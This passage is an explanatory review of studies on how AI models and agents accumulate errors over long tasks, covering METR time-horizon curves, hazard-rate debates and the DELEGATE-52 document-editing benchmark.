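Larger models made fewer unsupported claims in both columns of the table, but the first column fell faster, so errors became more clustered. This is a narrower claim than Chakrabarti's conclusion that bigger models are less reliable. The larger model's errors were also more concentrated toward the end of an answer. In one set of prompts, the share of unsupported claims rose from 11% at the start to about 28% at the end for the 32-billion-parameter model, and from 63% to about 72% for the smallest. The larger model was still far more accurate at the end of an answer than the smallest was at the start.

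Even among mixed answers, unsupported claims could also cluster because some topics are harder than others. Suppose that 20% of claims are unsupported in answers on easier topics and 60% in answers on harder ones, that each kind makes up half of the answers, and that claims within an answer are independent. The chance that a claim is unsupported is then 50% after an unsupported claim and 33% after a supported one. The relative risk is 1.5, although no error has caused another. Restricting the analysis to mixed answers would remove few long answers, because nearly all of them would be mixed on both kinds of topic. The rise towards the end could likewise occur because answers begin with well-known facts and move on to obscure ones.

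Chakrabarti's intervention is better evidence that errors can be reduced while a model is answering. At points where the model's token probabilities differed strongly from those of a larger model, the intervention reduced the weight of tokens on which the two disagreed unusually much, while keeping their average disagreement the same. This cut the rate of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35–74% across six models. But the method draws on the larger model's knowledge, so it could prevent later errors even if the first error had not caused them. Chakrabarti presents it as an upper limit on what such control could achieve, since a user running the larger model could ask that model instead.

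Later errors were also harder to detect by comparing sampled answers. For false claims that directly followed another false claim, disagreement in meaning between the samples was 28–34% lower than for the first false claim. Comparing samples may therefore detect the first error in a series but miss many of the later ones.

### Where agents first go wrong

Agents can get feedback that a model writing a factual answer does not, such as a failed test or an error message. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on software repairs, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run. For software and terminal tasks, the researchers also had labels for every step.

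| | Software repairs | Terminal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Task solved despite a first mistake | 72% | 19% |

A step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. As with false claims, some of this could be because some tasks are harder than others, but most of it is probably because later steps inherit earlier mistakes. If an agent adopts a bad plan, the steps that carry it out are wrong too. Language models classified 58% of the mistakes in the first third of a run as new, compared with 39% in the last third.

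The first two rows of the table are fairly similar for the two kinds of task, but recovery rates differ greatly. In software repairs, the agents' reasoning overlooked the mistake in 76% of cases, yet most of these runs still succeeded. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to tests and error messages, which expose mistakes and confirm repairs. In terminal tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but received too little feedback to fix it. Agents solved the task in 30.5% of all runs with a first mistake, a figure that mainly reflects the terminal tasks, which make up almost three quarters of the collection. The researchers describe the recovery results as directional because the samples are smaller.

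Repairs fit easily into the simple model. If an agent repairs a share c of its errors, only the others count, and the effective step accuracy is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − c).

If each step is 99% accurate and agents repair no errors, 37% of 100-step tasks succeed. If agents repaired 19% of errors, 44% would succeed, and if they repaired 72%, about 76% would. The recovery rates in the table are for whole runs, which can contain several errors, so these estimates are only a rough guide to how much feedback matters.

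Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had Claude trace the cause of failure in 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the task failed, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. A problem was flagged in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. That last result partly follows from studying only failed runs, because a run in which agents had fixed a fatal error would probably have succeeded and been left out.

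The median first error can come early even if every step is equally risky. If each step of a 100-step task has a 4% chance of error, nearly all runs contain an error, and in half of those the first one occurs within the first 17 steps. A check at the end of the task then comes long after the first mistake.

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single decisive mistake. A model in which one wrong step ends the task describes these runs poorly, even if it happens to predict the right success rate.

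### Checking and voting

If someone can check parts of a task, splitting it up saves a lot of work. Suppose each step of a 100-step task succeeds 99% of the time, and a perfect check at the end catches failed attempts, which then restart from the beginning. The task takes 2.7 attempts on average, or about 273 steps. With the same check after every 10 steps, each block succeeds 90% of the time, and the whole task takes about 111 steps on average. The saving depends on a check that catches errors reliably, such as a good set of software tests.

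Checks by the model itself are weaker. When Sinha and colleagues told models to verify their earlier totals at each turn, Gemma3 models did better at first, but the extra text soon filled the available space and their accuracy collapsed. Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while checking. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), also reports that self-correction does not reliably improve reasoning without outside information.

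Separate models did not find mistakes reliably either. Rahman and colleagues asked six large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, to find the first mistake in failed runs. The best located the exact step in 27% of software repairs and 32% of terminal tasks. They then trained Scout, a small 4-billion-parameter model, on the annotated runs and used it to choose the best of several attempts at each task. Success rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on one terminal benchmark and from 75.6% to 78.0% on one software benchmark. These gains come from discarding bad runs, not from repairing errors while the agent works. Like averaging several runs, the method is unsuitable for actions such as issuing refunds.

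If a task consists of small steps with a definite answer, several separate calls to a model can vote on each step. To complete a million-step task half the time, a model must average no more than about 0.7 errors per million steps. The table shows how much voting could in principle help with such a task, assuming that each vote is right 99% of the time and independent of the others.

| Votes on each step | Chance of a wrong majority | Million-step tasks completed |
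|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically none |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.005% |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 71% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 99% |

Every two extra votes cut the error rate by a factor of about 30, so the number of votes needs to grow only slowly as the task gets longer. This depends on the votes' errors being independent, which is hard to achieve. When Sinha and colleagues tried voting on the running-total task with a Gemma3 model that answered directly, it helped only slightly, perhaps because the samples often shared the same error. Extra votes also make failure more likely if the model gets even one of the million steps wrong more often than right.

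Splitting a task also limits how much of its earlier output the model has in context. Sinha and colleagues found that Gemma3 stayed accurate for longer when its context held only the most recent turns. This works for a running total because the next step needs only the last total from the earlier steps. An agent writing a long report may need a detail from the first page, and removing it could cause a new error.

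### Whether long outputs must go wrong

LeCun's conclusion follows if every token has at least some fixed chance of an irreparable error, but the formula does not specify how large that chance is. At one irreparable error in 100 steps, a model can do little on its own. At the rate implied by GPT-5's additions, it would complete nearly 7,000 steps half the time. So even if performance must eventually decline, the decline can come too late to matter for a particular task.

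The assumption that errors can't be repaired is also often false. A reasoning model can write a wrong intermediate result, notice it and continue from a corrected one. Software agents recovered from most of their first mistakes with the help of tests. If errors are repaired at a constant rate, the chance of success still decays exponentially, but more slowly. Voting or checks that get stricter with the length of a task can stop the decline over any chosen length. All of this is possible with autoregressive generation. But the successful cases depended on reasoning, outside feedback or a task that splits neatly into steps, so they don't show that models avoid drift on their own.

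Exponential decay is a fair approximation for a set of similar tasks whose steps are about equally hard, provided that errors are independent and agents repair a steady share of them. Copying entries from forms into a database might come close to meeting these conditions. A mixture of easy and hard tasks will produce more successes on long tasks than the formula predicts, while tasks that require more to be remembered as they get longer will produce fewer. Chen and colleagues list it as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. The formula applies even less directly when success is plotted against the time people need for a task, because an hour of human work does not correspond to a fixed number of model steps.

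Users can test the approximation on their own work. If a model completes 90% of 10-step tasks, the formula predicts 73% for 30 steps and 35% for 100. A few dozen trials at 30 steps would reveal a large error in the prediction before anyone relies on the model for 100-step tasks. If the model does much worse than 73%, the later steps are probably harder or the errors are accumulating. If it does much better, the tasks probably differ in difficulty, and knowing which ones the model always completes would be useful.

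## What success rates by task length show

Few users know how many steps a model will need for a task, but most can estimate how long the task would take a person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. Its chart of how long a task each new model can complete is one of the best-known illustrations of AI progress. In the same data, success rates fall as tasks get longer, and researchers disagree about what this implies about how models fail.

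### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, using 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest 30 hours. The tasks include identifying which of four files is a shell script (3 seconds), fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and writing a much faster version of a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). Automatic checks score every attempt.

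Skilled professionals with about five years' experience on average did the tasks first. The researchers took the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours. For 21 tasks they had no such times and used their own estimates. Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and the researchers fitted a logistic curve to its results:

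P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β says how steeply success falls. This is the item response curve with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. At t = h the model succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 80%, which is h/4^(1/β), or a quarter of h if β = 1.

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is 5, the fitted curve gives a success rate of 88% on tasks a tenth as long as the model's 50% horizon, 35% on tasks twice as long as the horizon and 12% on tasks ten times as long. Success therefore falls gradually as tasks get longer, and a model can still fail on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon.

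The 80% horizon also comes from the fitted curve, not from a separate measurement. The curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit short and long tasks independently (METR, 2026). If a model starts to solve a few more very long tasks, the curve flattens and the 80% horizon can shrink, even though the model does no worse on short tasks.

### How well human time predicts success

When Kwa and colleagues averaged success rates over all models, the logarithm of the time humans take on a task accounted for about 80% of the variation. This link is much closer than the one between human difficulty and model errors in the Spelling Bee. But METR's tasks take humans anywhere from a second to 30 hours, and a measure that predicts success across such a wide range may be of little use for comparing a one-hour task with a two-hour one.

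Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, looked for task lengths at which human time poorly predicts how difficult a task is for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from the results of 26 models on METR's later, larger set of 228 tasks. METR assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. When Nguyen and Fithian allowed a curved relationship, it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range are hardly more difficult for models than shorter ones. A model whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

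The new curve, fitted to some groups of tasks, predicted success on the others better than a version of METR's curve by all 12 scores used. Most of the gain came from models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, such as GPT-4o. The two curves are nearly the same for the strongest models, so the new one matters more for the history of time horizons than for predicting what a current model can do.

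Success rates also vary widely among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the organization updates with new results, describes GPT-5's performance on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, close to its 50% horizon at the time. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run of every task had had a 50% chance of success, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

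Across models, Nguyen and Fithian found that all runs of a task had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the chance of success had depended only on how long the task takes humans. Near its horizon, a model thus tends to succeed consistently on some tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than vary between runs of the same task. Much of the variation that human time doesn't explain comes from stable differences between tasks, which a user could in principle learn.

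Outside software, the time a task takes a human can be a much worse predictor of whether a model succeeds. METR found that time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues in which human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Even within software, OpenAI saw no correlation between success and pay on a set of freelance programming jobs, although pay should roughly reflect working time. METR has no explanation for this.

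### Where measurement stands

METR's estimates have become less precise as models have improved. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours and an interval from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest ones available. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

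In METR's update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that such progress is becoming harder to measure. The new task set has much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks about a working week long. That figure is second-hand, so it is best read as an order of magnitude.

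The studies of how success falls with length all use METR's two earlier sets of tasks, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and TH1.1 with 228.

### A constant hazard rate

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for the fall. An agent might have the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a person would need. This is the p^n model with human minutes in place of steps. Success then decays like a radioactive substance:

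P(success) = 0.5^(t/h).

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life, and doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The horizon for any other success rate q follows from h:

horizon at q = h × ln q / ln 0.5.

For q = 0.8 this gives 0.32h, about a third of the 50% horizon. For q = 0.99 it gives 0.0145h, about one seventieth. An agent that completes half of all 10-hour tasks would then be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than 9 minutes.

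METR's 80% horizons are a quarter to a sixth of its 50% horizons, which is shorter than this rule predicts. Ord checked his prediction against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. He considered this ratio of a quarter close enough to a third, given the noise. The larger gaps that METR found for other models are only weak evidence against the rule, because METR estimates its 80% horizons from a fitted logistic curve. Ord found that exponential curves, which have one parameter instead of two, fit the underlying success rates roughly as well as METR's logistic curves.

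People did not fit the rule. Their success rate was about 50% on tasks of an hour and a half, so it should have fallen to about 0.4% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord gives the expected rate as about 6% because he mistakenly halved the rate at each doubling of task length instead of squaring it. He suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the data might simply combine people of different ability. In a footnote he added that a mixture of easier and harder tasks could distort the curves for AI agents in the same way.

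### A hazard rate that seems to fall

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton fitted the next simplest curve in survival analysis, the Weibull curve:

P(success) = exp(−(t/s)^k).

Here s sets the time scale, and the shape parameter k determines how the hazard rate changes during the task. The hazard rate is constant if k = 1, falls as the task goes on if k is below 1, and rises if k is above 1. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that Hamilton estimated k at between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people.

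These results changed Ord's mind. In February 2026, he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard rate. He was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model. The better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as one without it.

With k = 0.6, an agent succeeds on 35% of tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, compared with 25% under a constant hazard rate. On tasks half as long as the horizon, it succeeds 63% of the time instead of 71%. The choice of curve matters far more when work must be very reliable, as the following figures show for an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours.

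| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes |
| Logistic, with an 80% horizon of a fifth | 2 hours | 3 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

The 80% horizons in the last two rows would be hard to tell apart with moderately noisy data, yet the 99% horizons differ by a factor of almost six. This factor depends on the fitted parameters, and Ord gives a factor of 20 for METR's data. The logistic curve fits slightly better than the Weibull, but Ord finds the Weibull more plausible before looking at the data, and he concludes that 99% horizons are deeply uncertain.

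Measuring 99% horizons would take more tasks, not just more runs of the same ones. METR estimates that it would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks had wrong answer keys, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

### Two groups of tasks

Each point on METR's curve comes from different tasks, but Hamilton and Ord read the curve as a record of what happens during a task. No one observed an agent partway through a 16-hour task and found it less likely to fail than at the start. Zhao objects that such a curve can fall ever more slowly even if the agent's risk of failure doesn't drop during any task.

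Suppose that half the tasks of every length use a popular programming library and half use an obscure one. The agent has a constant hazard rate on both, with a half-life of 16 hours for the popular library and 1 hour for the obscure one.

| Task length | Popular library | Obscure library | All tasks, one run | All tasks, two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% | 58% |
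| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% | 45% |
| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% | 36% |
| 8 hours | 71% | 0.4% | 36% | 25% |

In the column for one run, the average hazard rate falls from 27% in the first hour to about 5% in the eighth because the longer successes come almost entirely from the popular library. The same thing happened with the uneven model in the p^n calculations. Neither kind of task follows this pattern by itself, so the column does not describe the history of a single task.

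Zhao proves that any logistic curve with β of 1 or less could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. A β in that range means the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which matches METR's factors of 4 to 6. A Weibull curve with k below 1 could also come from tasks with constant hazard rates, or even rising ones if the tasks differ enough from one another. Hamilton's result therefore describes fairly well how success varies with task length, but it can't support Ord's second conclusion about what happens as a task goes on. The comparison with people has the same weakness, since their low k could reflect differences in skill.

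### What repeated runs add

METR ran each task several times, and the repeated runs provide information that the curve does not. In the table, each entry in the last column equals the entry one row down in the previous column. Under a constant hazard rate, two successful runs of a two-hour task are exactly as likely as one successful run of a four-hour task, because both expose the agent to four hours of the same risk, whichever library the task uses.

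If the hazard rate fell during a task, the third and fourth hours of a four-hour task would be safer than the first two. Two runs of a two-hour task would then be riskier than one four-hour run, and their joint success rate would match that of a single task longer than four hours. If the hazard rate rose, it would match a task shorter than four hours. Zhao measures the distance in doublings of length:

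distance = log₂(length of the single task / length of the repeated task).

It is 1 if the hazard rate is constant, above 1 if the rate falls and below 1 if the rate rises. In the Weibull version of the model, it equals 1/k.

In METR's data, no model had a 95% confidence interval for distance entirely above 1, so Zhao found no evidence that hazard rates fall within tasks. For many models, the interval was entirely below 1. GPT-5's distance in TH1.0 was 0.27, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.48. GPT-5 was about as likely to succeed twice on a one-hour task as to succeed once on a 1.2-hour task. If the hazard rate were constant, the single task would have to be two hours long. Taken at face value, these results mean that the hazard rate rises as the work proceeds, the opposite of Ord's revised view.

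Several assumptions stand behind that reading, and METR's data can't confirm any of them:

- Runs of the same task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. A server fault that hits several runs at once would make them agree more often and create a false sign of a rising hazard rate.
- Long tasks have the same mix of easy and hard material as short ones.
- METR's decisions about which runs to repeat or discard don't depend on how they turned out.
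- The overall curve is logistic.
- A long task is like a short one that continues for longer, with no change in kind.

To reduce the first problem, Zhao also compared only runs from different batches, counting a new batch whenever start times were at least an hour apart. With this restriction, the results differ between the two sets of tasks.

| Leading models with an interval entirely below 1 | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
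|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Runs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people had completed against the clock | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The last row considerably weakens the case for a rising hazard rate. In the newer set, the result disappears without the tasks whose human times are only estimates, and Zhao has not found the reason. Even if the result holds up, it could mean either that errors accumulate during a task or that a task's difficulty grows faster than the time people need for it. Testing which is right would take experiments on the same task at several lengths. Zhao also discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematics, coding and drafting, and takes responsibility for having checked it. The argument about mixtures does not depend on the data analysis, and the table with the two libraries is enough to show that it is right.

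Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's finding that the task length at which four runs all succeed half the time is about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The half-life rule, which assumes a constant hazard rate, would make it 4 times shorter. Someone who needs the same job done correctly four times can therefore rely on a model for longer tasks than the rule predicts, because a model that succeeds at a task once tends to succeed at it again.

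### Typical tasks and random tasks

"80% success" is also ambiguous because tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. As Moss (2026) explains in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, it can refer to the length at which a model has an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for that length, or the length at which it has an 80% chance of completing a randomly chosen task of that length.

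The task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time overall is shorter than the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of average difficulty. Suppose that at some length the model succeeds 80% of the time on the half of tasks that are of average difficulty, 95% on the easiest quarter and 30% on the hardest quarter. Its overall success rate is then about 71%, because the hard tasks lower the average by more than the easy ones can raise it. To reach 80% overall, the tasks must be shorter.

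Moss fitted an item response model in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes a human, plus a random deviation. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but less than a minute for one chosen at random. METR's figure was 15 minutes. Moss concluded that METR's 80% horizons are too long by roughly a factor of ten because they refer to tasks of average difficulty.

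METR's researchers objected in the comments that their curve uses all runs at each task length, including those on unusually hard tasks, so it comes closer to describing a random task. Moss withdrew the description of METR's method but was not convinced that the method measures random tasks either. A statistician who works with METR then reported a similar analysis in which the 80% horizons of recent leading models were about twice as long as METR's, not a tenth as long.

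The disagreement probably comes from noise in the human times. The statistician recalled hearing that, on some tasks with both an estimated and a measured time, only 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss treated all times as exact, so an error in a human time looked like unusual difficulty for the model. This makes tasks appear more varied than they are and shortens the horizon for a random task. Moss's factor of ten is therefore probably too large. But reasonable analyses of the same runs can differ this much, so an 80% horizon is a rough figure even for the tasks that were tested.

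### What a user may infer from a task's length

Task lengths on METR's curve are the times that professionals new to each task took, so a user looking up a task needs a newcomer's time. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real repairs to METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers, and models did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. A repair that takes a maintainer one hour should therefore count as a task of 5 to 18 hours. For the model with a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours, the predicted chance of success on that repair is between 38% and 65%. Using the maintainer's one hour would give 88%.

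The curve also applies only to tasks like METR's, which have complete instructions and a clear test of success. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on "messier" tasks of the same length, such as those with a changing environment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that models manage far shorter tasks in real work than the chart implies.

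Within these limits, length is useful for coarse comparisons. A tenfold difference matters a great deal, unless both tasks are in the flat range between 2 and 30 minutes, but a difference of a third is almost useless for predicting success. One trial run can be more informative than length. In the example with the two libraries, a two-hour task has a 58% chance of success. For a second run of the same task, the chance rises to 77% if the first run succeeded and drops to 32% if it failed. The user can apply this result without knowing that the library makes the difference.

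METR's curve doesn't show when to check an agent's work. After six hours without a visible mistake, an agent may be less likely, more likely or equally likely to fail in the next hour, and the success rates are compatible with all three. A user who relaxes supervision after a good start is assuming that the hazard rate falls over time, but Zhao could not find such a fall.

Curves fitted to success rates don't give a reliable maximum task length for work that must succeed 99% of the time. For the agent with the 10-hour horizon, the estimates ranged from half a minute to nine minutes, depending on the curve. Users can test reliability directly, but this is slow. An agent that fails 1% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 300 independent trials without an error, so a user needs about 300 error-free trials on representative tasks to claim at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence.

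## What happens when multi-step work is delegated

Hardly anyone runs 300 trials before handing a job to a model. Someone who wants their accounts reorganized usually has one set of accounts, several changes in mind and little time to check each change. The largest study of this situation measured how much of a document remains intact after a long series of unchecked edits.

### One ledger, split and merged

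*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) introduced DELEGATE-52, a benchmark of document editing in 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each of its 310 sets of materials contains a real document of 2,000–5,000 tokens, usually 5 to 10 editing tasks, and related documents that the tasks don't require.

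Scoring an edit normally requires comparing it with a correct version prepared by an expert. The researchers avoided this by pairing every edit with its inverse. For example, one document is the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit. The model first splits the ledger into separate files, one for each category of expense. In a new session, with no memory of the first, it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result has the same content as the original. If it loses 3 of 100 transactions while splitting the ledger, the merge can't restore them, and the score is at most 97%.

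The next round trip, perhaps converting the amounts to euros and back, starts from whatever the first one produced. After k edits, the score is

score after k edits = similarity(original document, document after k/2 round trips).

A separate program for each domain measures the similarity by comparing content, not wording. In a recipe, changing 200 g of butter to 0.2 kg doesn't affect the score, but changing it to 800 g lowers it. Ingredients and steps each count for 40% of a recipe's score and tips for 20%. Because content can be present but wrong, and the parts have different weights, a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the text is missing.

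The main experiment put 19 models through ten round trips, or 20 edits. The three best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, lost an average of 25% of the content. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%.

| Model | Score after 2 edits | Score after 20 edits | Runs with a drop of 10 points or more | Share of all losses from such drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 38% | 86% |
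| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 73.1 | 50% | 86% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55% | 81% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 61% | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 72% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 14.7 | 96% | 96% |

### Large losses in a few round trips

Most round trips did little damage, and a few large drops caused most of the loss, although the averages suggest that documents decline gradually. Depending on the model, drops of at least 10 points in a single round trip accounted for 81–97% of all losses. Gemini 3.1 Pro had no such drops in 62% of its runs. In the other 38%, they added up to about 50 points per run, so few documents lost close to the model's average of 19 points.

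The losses were concentrated in time, but the data don't show whether each large drop came from one mistake or many. A model could lose 10 points in one round trip by applying one wrong exchange rate to every amount in a ledger or by garbling 15 unrelated entries.

The type of damage also changed as models improved. In the weakest models, missing content accounted for 70–73% of the loss. In Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it accounted for 22–27%, and most of the loss came from content that was still there but wrong. A few wrong amounts in a ledger of the right length are harder to notice than a ledger that has shrunk by a third, so users are less likely to see the better models' errors, even though there are fewer of them.

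Across all 19 models, the rank correlation between scores after two edits and after 20 is 0.97, so a short test orders the models almost correctly. Laban and colleagues write that performance after two edits does not predict performance after 20, which is too strong as a general statement. But a short test can't separate models that start within a point or two of each other, and it gives a poor estimate of how much content will be left. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored 91.5 and 91.1 after two edits, but 48.3 and 64.1 after 20. If each two-edit round trip had removed the same share of the remaining content as the first, they would have ended at 41 and 39.

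Both did better than that, perhaps partly because the edits repeat. Most documents had fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips reused some. In a separate test on one document per domain, GPT-5.4 ended at 67 when the tasks varied and at 87 when it repeated a single task ten times. The researchers conclude that new kinds of edits cause most of the damage. A repeated edit may also do less damage because the first use has already done some of it. For example, if a conversion strips out the comments, repeating it can't remove them again. Either way, a user with time for only a few checks should make them after the first use of each kind of edit.

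Scores kept falling in longer runs, though more slowly. After 100 edits, GPT-5.4's score was below 60. Longer documents also lost more. In a test on documents from five domains, GPT-5.4's final score was 91 for documents of about 1,000 tokens and 60 for those of about 10,000. After the first two edits, the gap had been 7 points. In the main test, leaving out related documents that the task didn't require raised GPT-5.4's final score from 71.5 to 77.8.

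### Python and less common formats

Most models did little damage to Python programs. Seventeen of the 19 scored at least 98% after 20 edits, the researchers' standard for being ready for delegated work. Gemini 3.1 Pro met that standard in 11 of the 52 domains, and no other model met it in more. Across all models and domains, about 80% of final scores were 80% or lower. Financial earnings statements and music notation were among the domains where files were heavily damaged.

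This pattern fits training coverage, since public code collections contain far more Python than weaving patterns. When the researchers chose the domains, they counted the files in each format on the code-sharing site GitHub as a rough measure of coverage. But they didn't use these counts when analyzing what makes a document hard to edit, so the study doesn't establish how closely losses follow coverage.

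Other explanations are also possible. Developers can check code automatically, so models probably practise on it heavily during reinforcement learning. The structure of a document also matters. In single round trips, GPT-5.2 lost less on repetitive documents and more on those closest to ordinary prose. It averaged 97.3% in science and engineering and 89.9% in the everyday domains. Models have seen far more ordinary prose than crystallography files, so if frequency alone explained the losses, the everyday domains would have scored higher. The scoring could also contribute, because each domain has its own scoring program and a point lost in Python may not equal a point lost in a recipe. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train models on more or less of a given format, as in the controlled experiments on word frequency.

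The kind of edit predicted losses only weakly. GPT-5.2 averaged 94.0% on tasks that required one kind of operation, such as sorting, and 82.6% on tasks that combined five. Splitting and merging was the hardest operation, but its correlation with the score was −0.08, so it accounted for less than 1% of the variation between round trips. Users can expect more trouble from complicated edits on average, but they can't reliably predict from the kind of edit whether a particular one will go wrong.

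### What the test leaves out

In DELEGATE-52, the model gets a complete instruction for each edit and returns the edited document, and no person answers questions or corrects mistakes between edits. Many users would notice a ruined ledger after a few edits and go back to an earlier copy. But the researchers expect unclear instructions and longer documents to make real work harder than their test. The study didn't include a comparison with people doing the same edits, so it can't show whether people would have done better.

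Every edit must also be reversible, which excludes summaries, deletions and changes of style. Some edits that would normally lose information become reversible if the model keeps a record, such as a file listing the original order of the sections, and the benchmark often uses this method. The score measures only whether the content was preserved, so a model that carries out half of an instruction and then undoes that half still scores well. GPT-5.4 judged a sample of steps and classified 17% as only partly carried out. The scores may therefore be somewhat too high.

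The most disputed result is that four GPT models did worse when given tools. In the main test, models wrote out the whole edited document. The researchers also tested these four with basic tools for reading files, writing files and running Python code. Their scores all fell, by an average of 6 points, with GPT-5.4 dropping from 71.5 to 68.3. Simon Willison objected in Hacker News' *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a reader discussion of the paper. He argued that a tool that writes a whole file still makes the model retype everything, whereas commercial coding assistants have commands that replace a single passage.

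This objection is convincing for local changes, such as correcting a date. It applies less clearly to splitting a ledger, where almost every line has to move, although a script could move the lines without retyping them. GPT-5.4 could have written such scripts, and it used code for 45% of its edits. The tasks also require some understanding of the text, so a short program can't do them alone. Laban and colleagues had already acknowledged that their tools were not state of the art.

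Microsoft Research's reply to the discussion, *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), describes the benchmark as a stress test, not a measure of how deployed products perform. It says such products can reduce losses with repeated verification and specialized tools, but it doesn't give figures for how much. The 25% is therefore best read as how much these models lose when they edit alone with little support, rather than as a forecast for a supervised assistant.

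### Newer models on other delegated work

The newest model tested in DELEGATE-52 dates from March 2026. Scores rose quickly, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, with 16 months between the versions tested. Results for later models come from other tests, which are too different to extend this trend.

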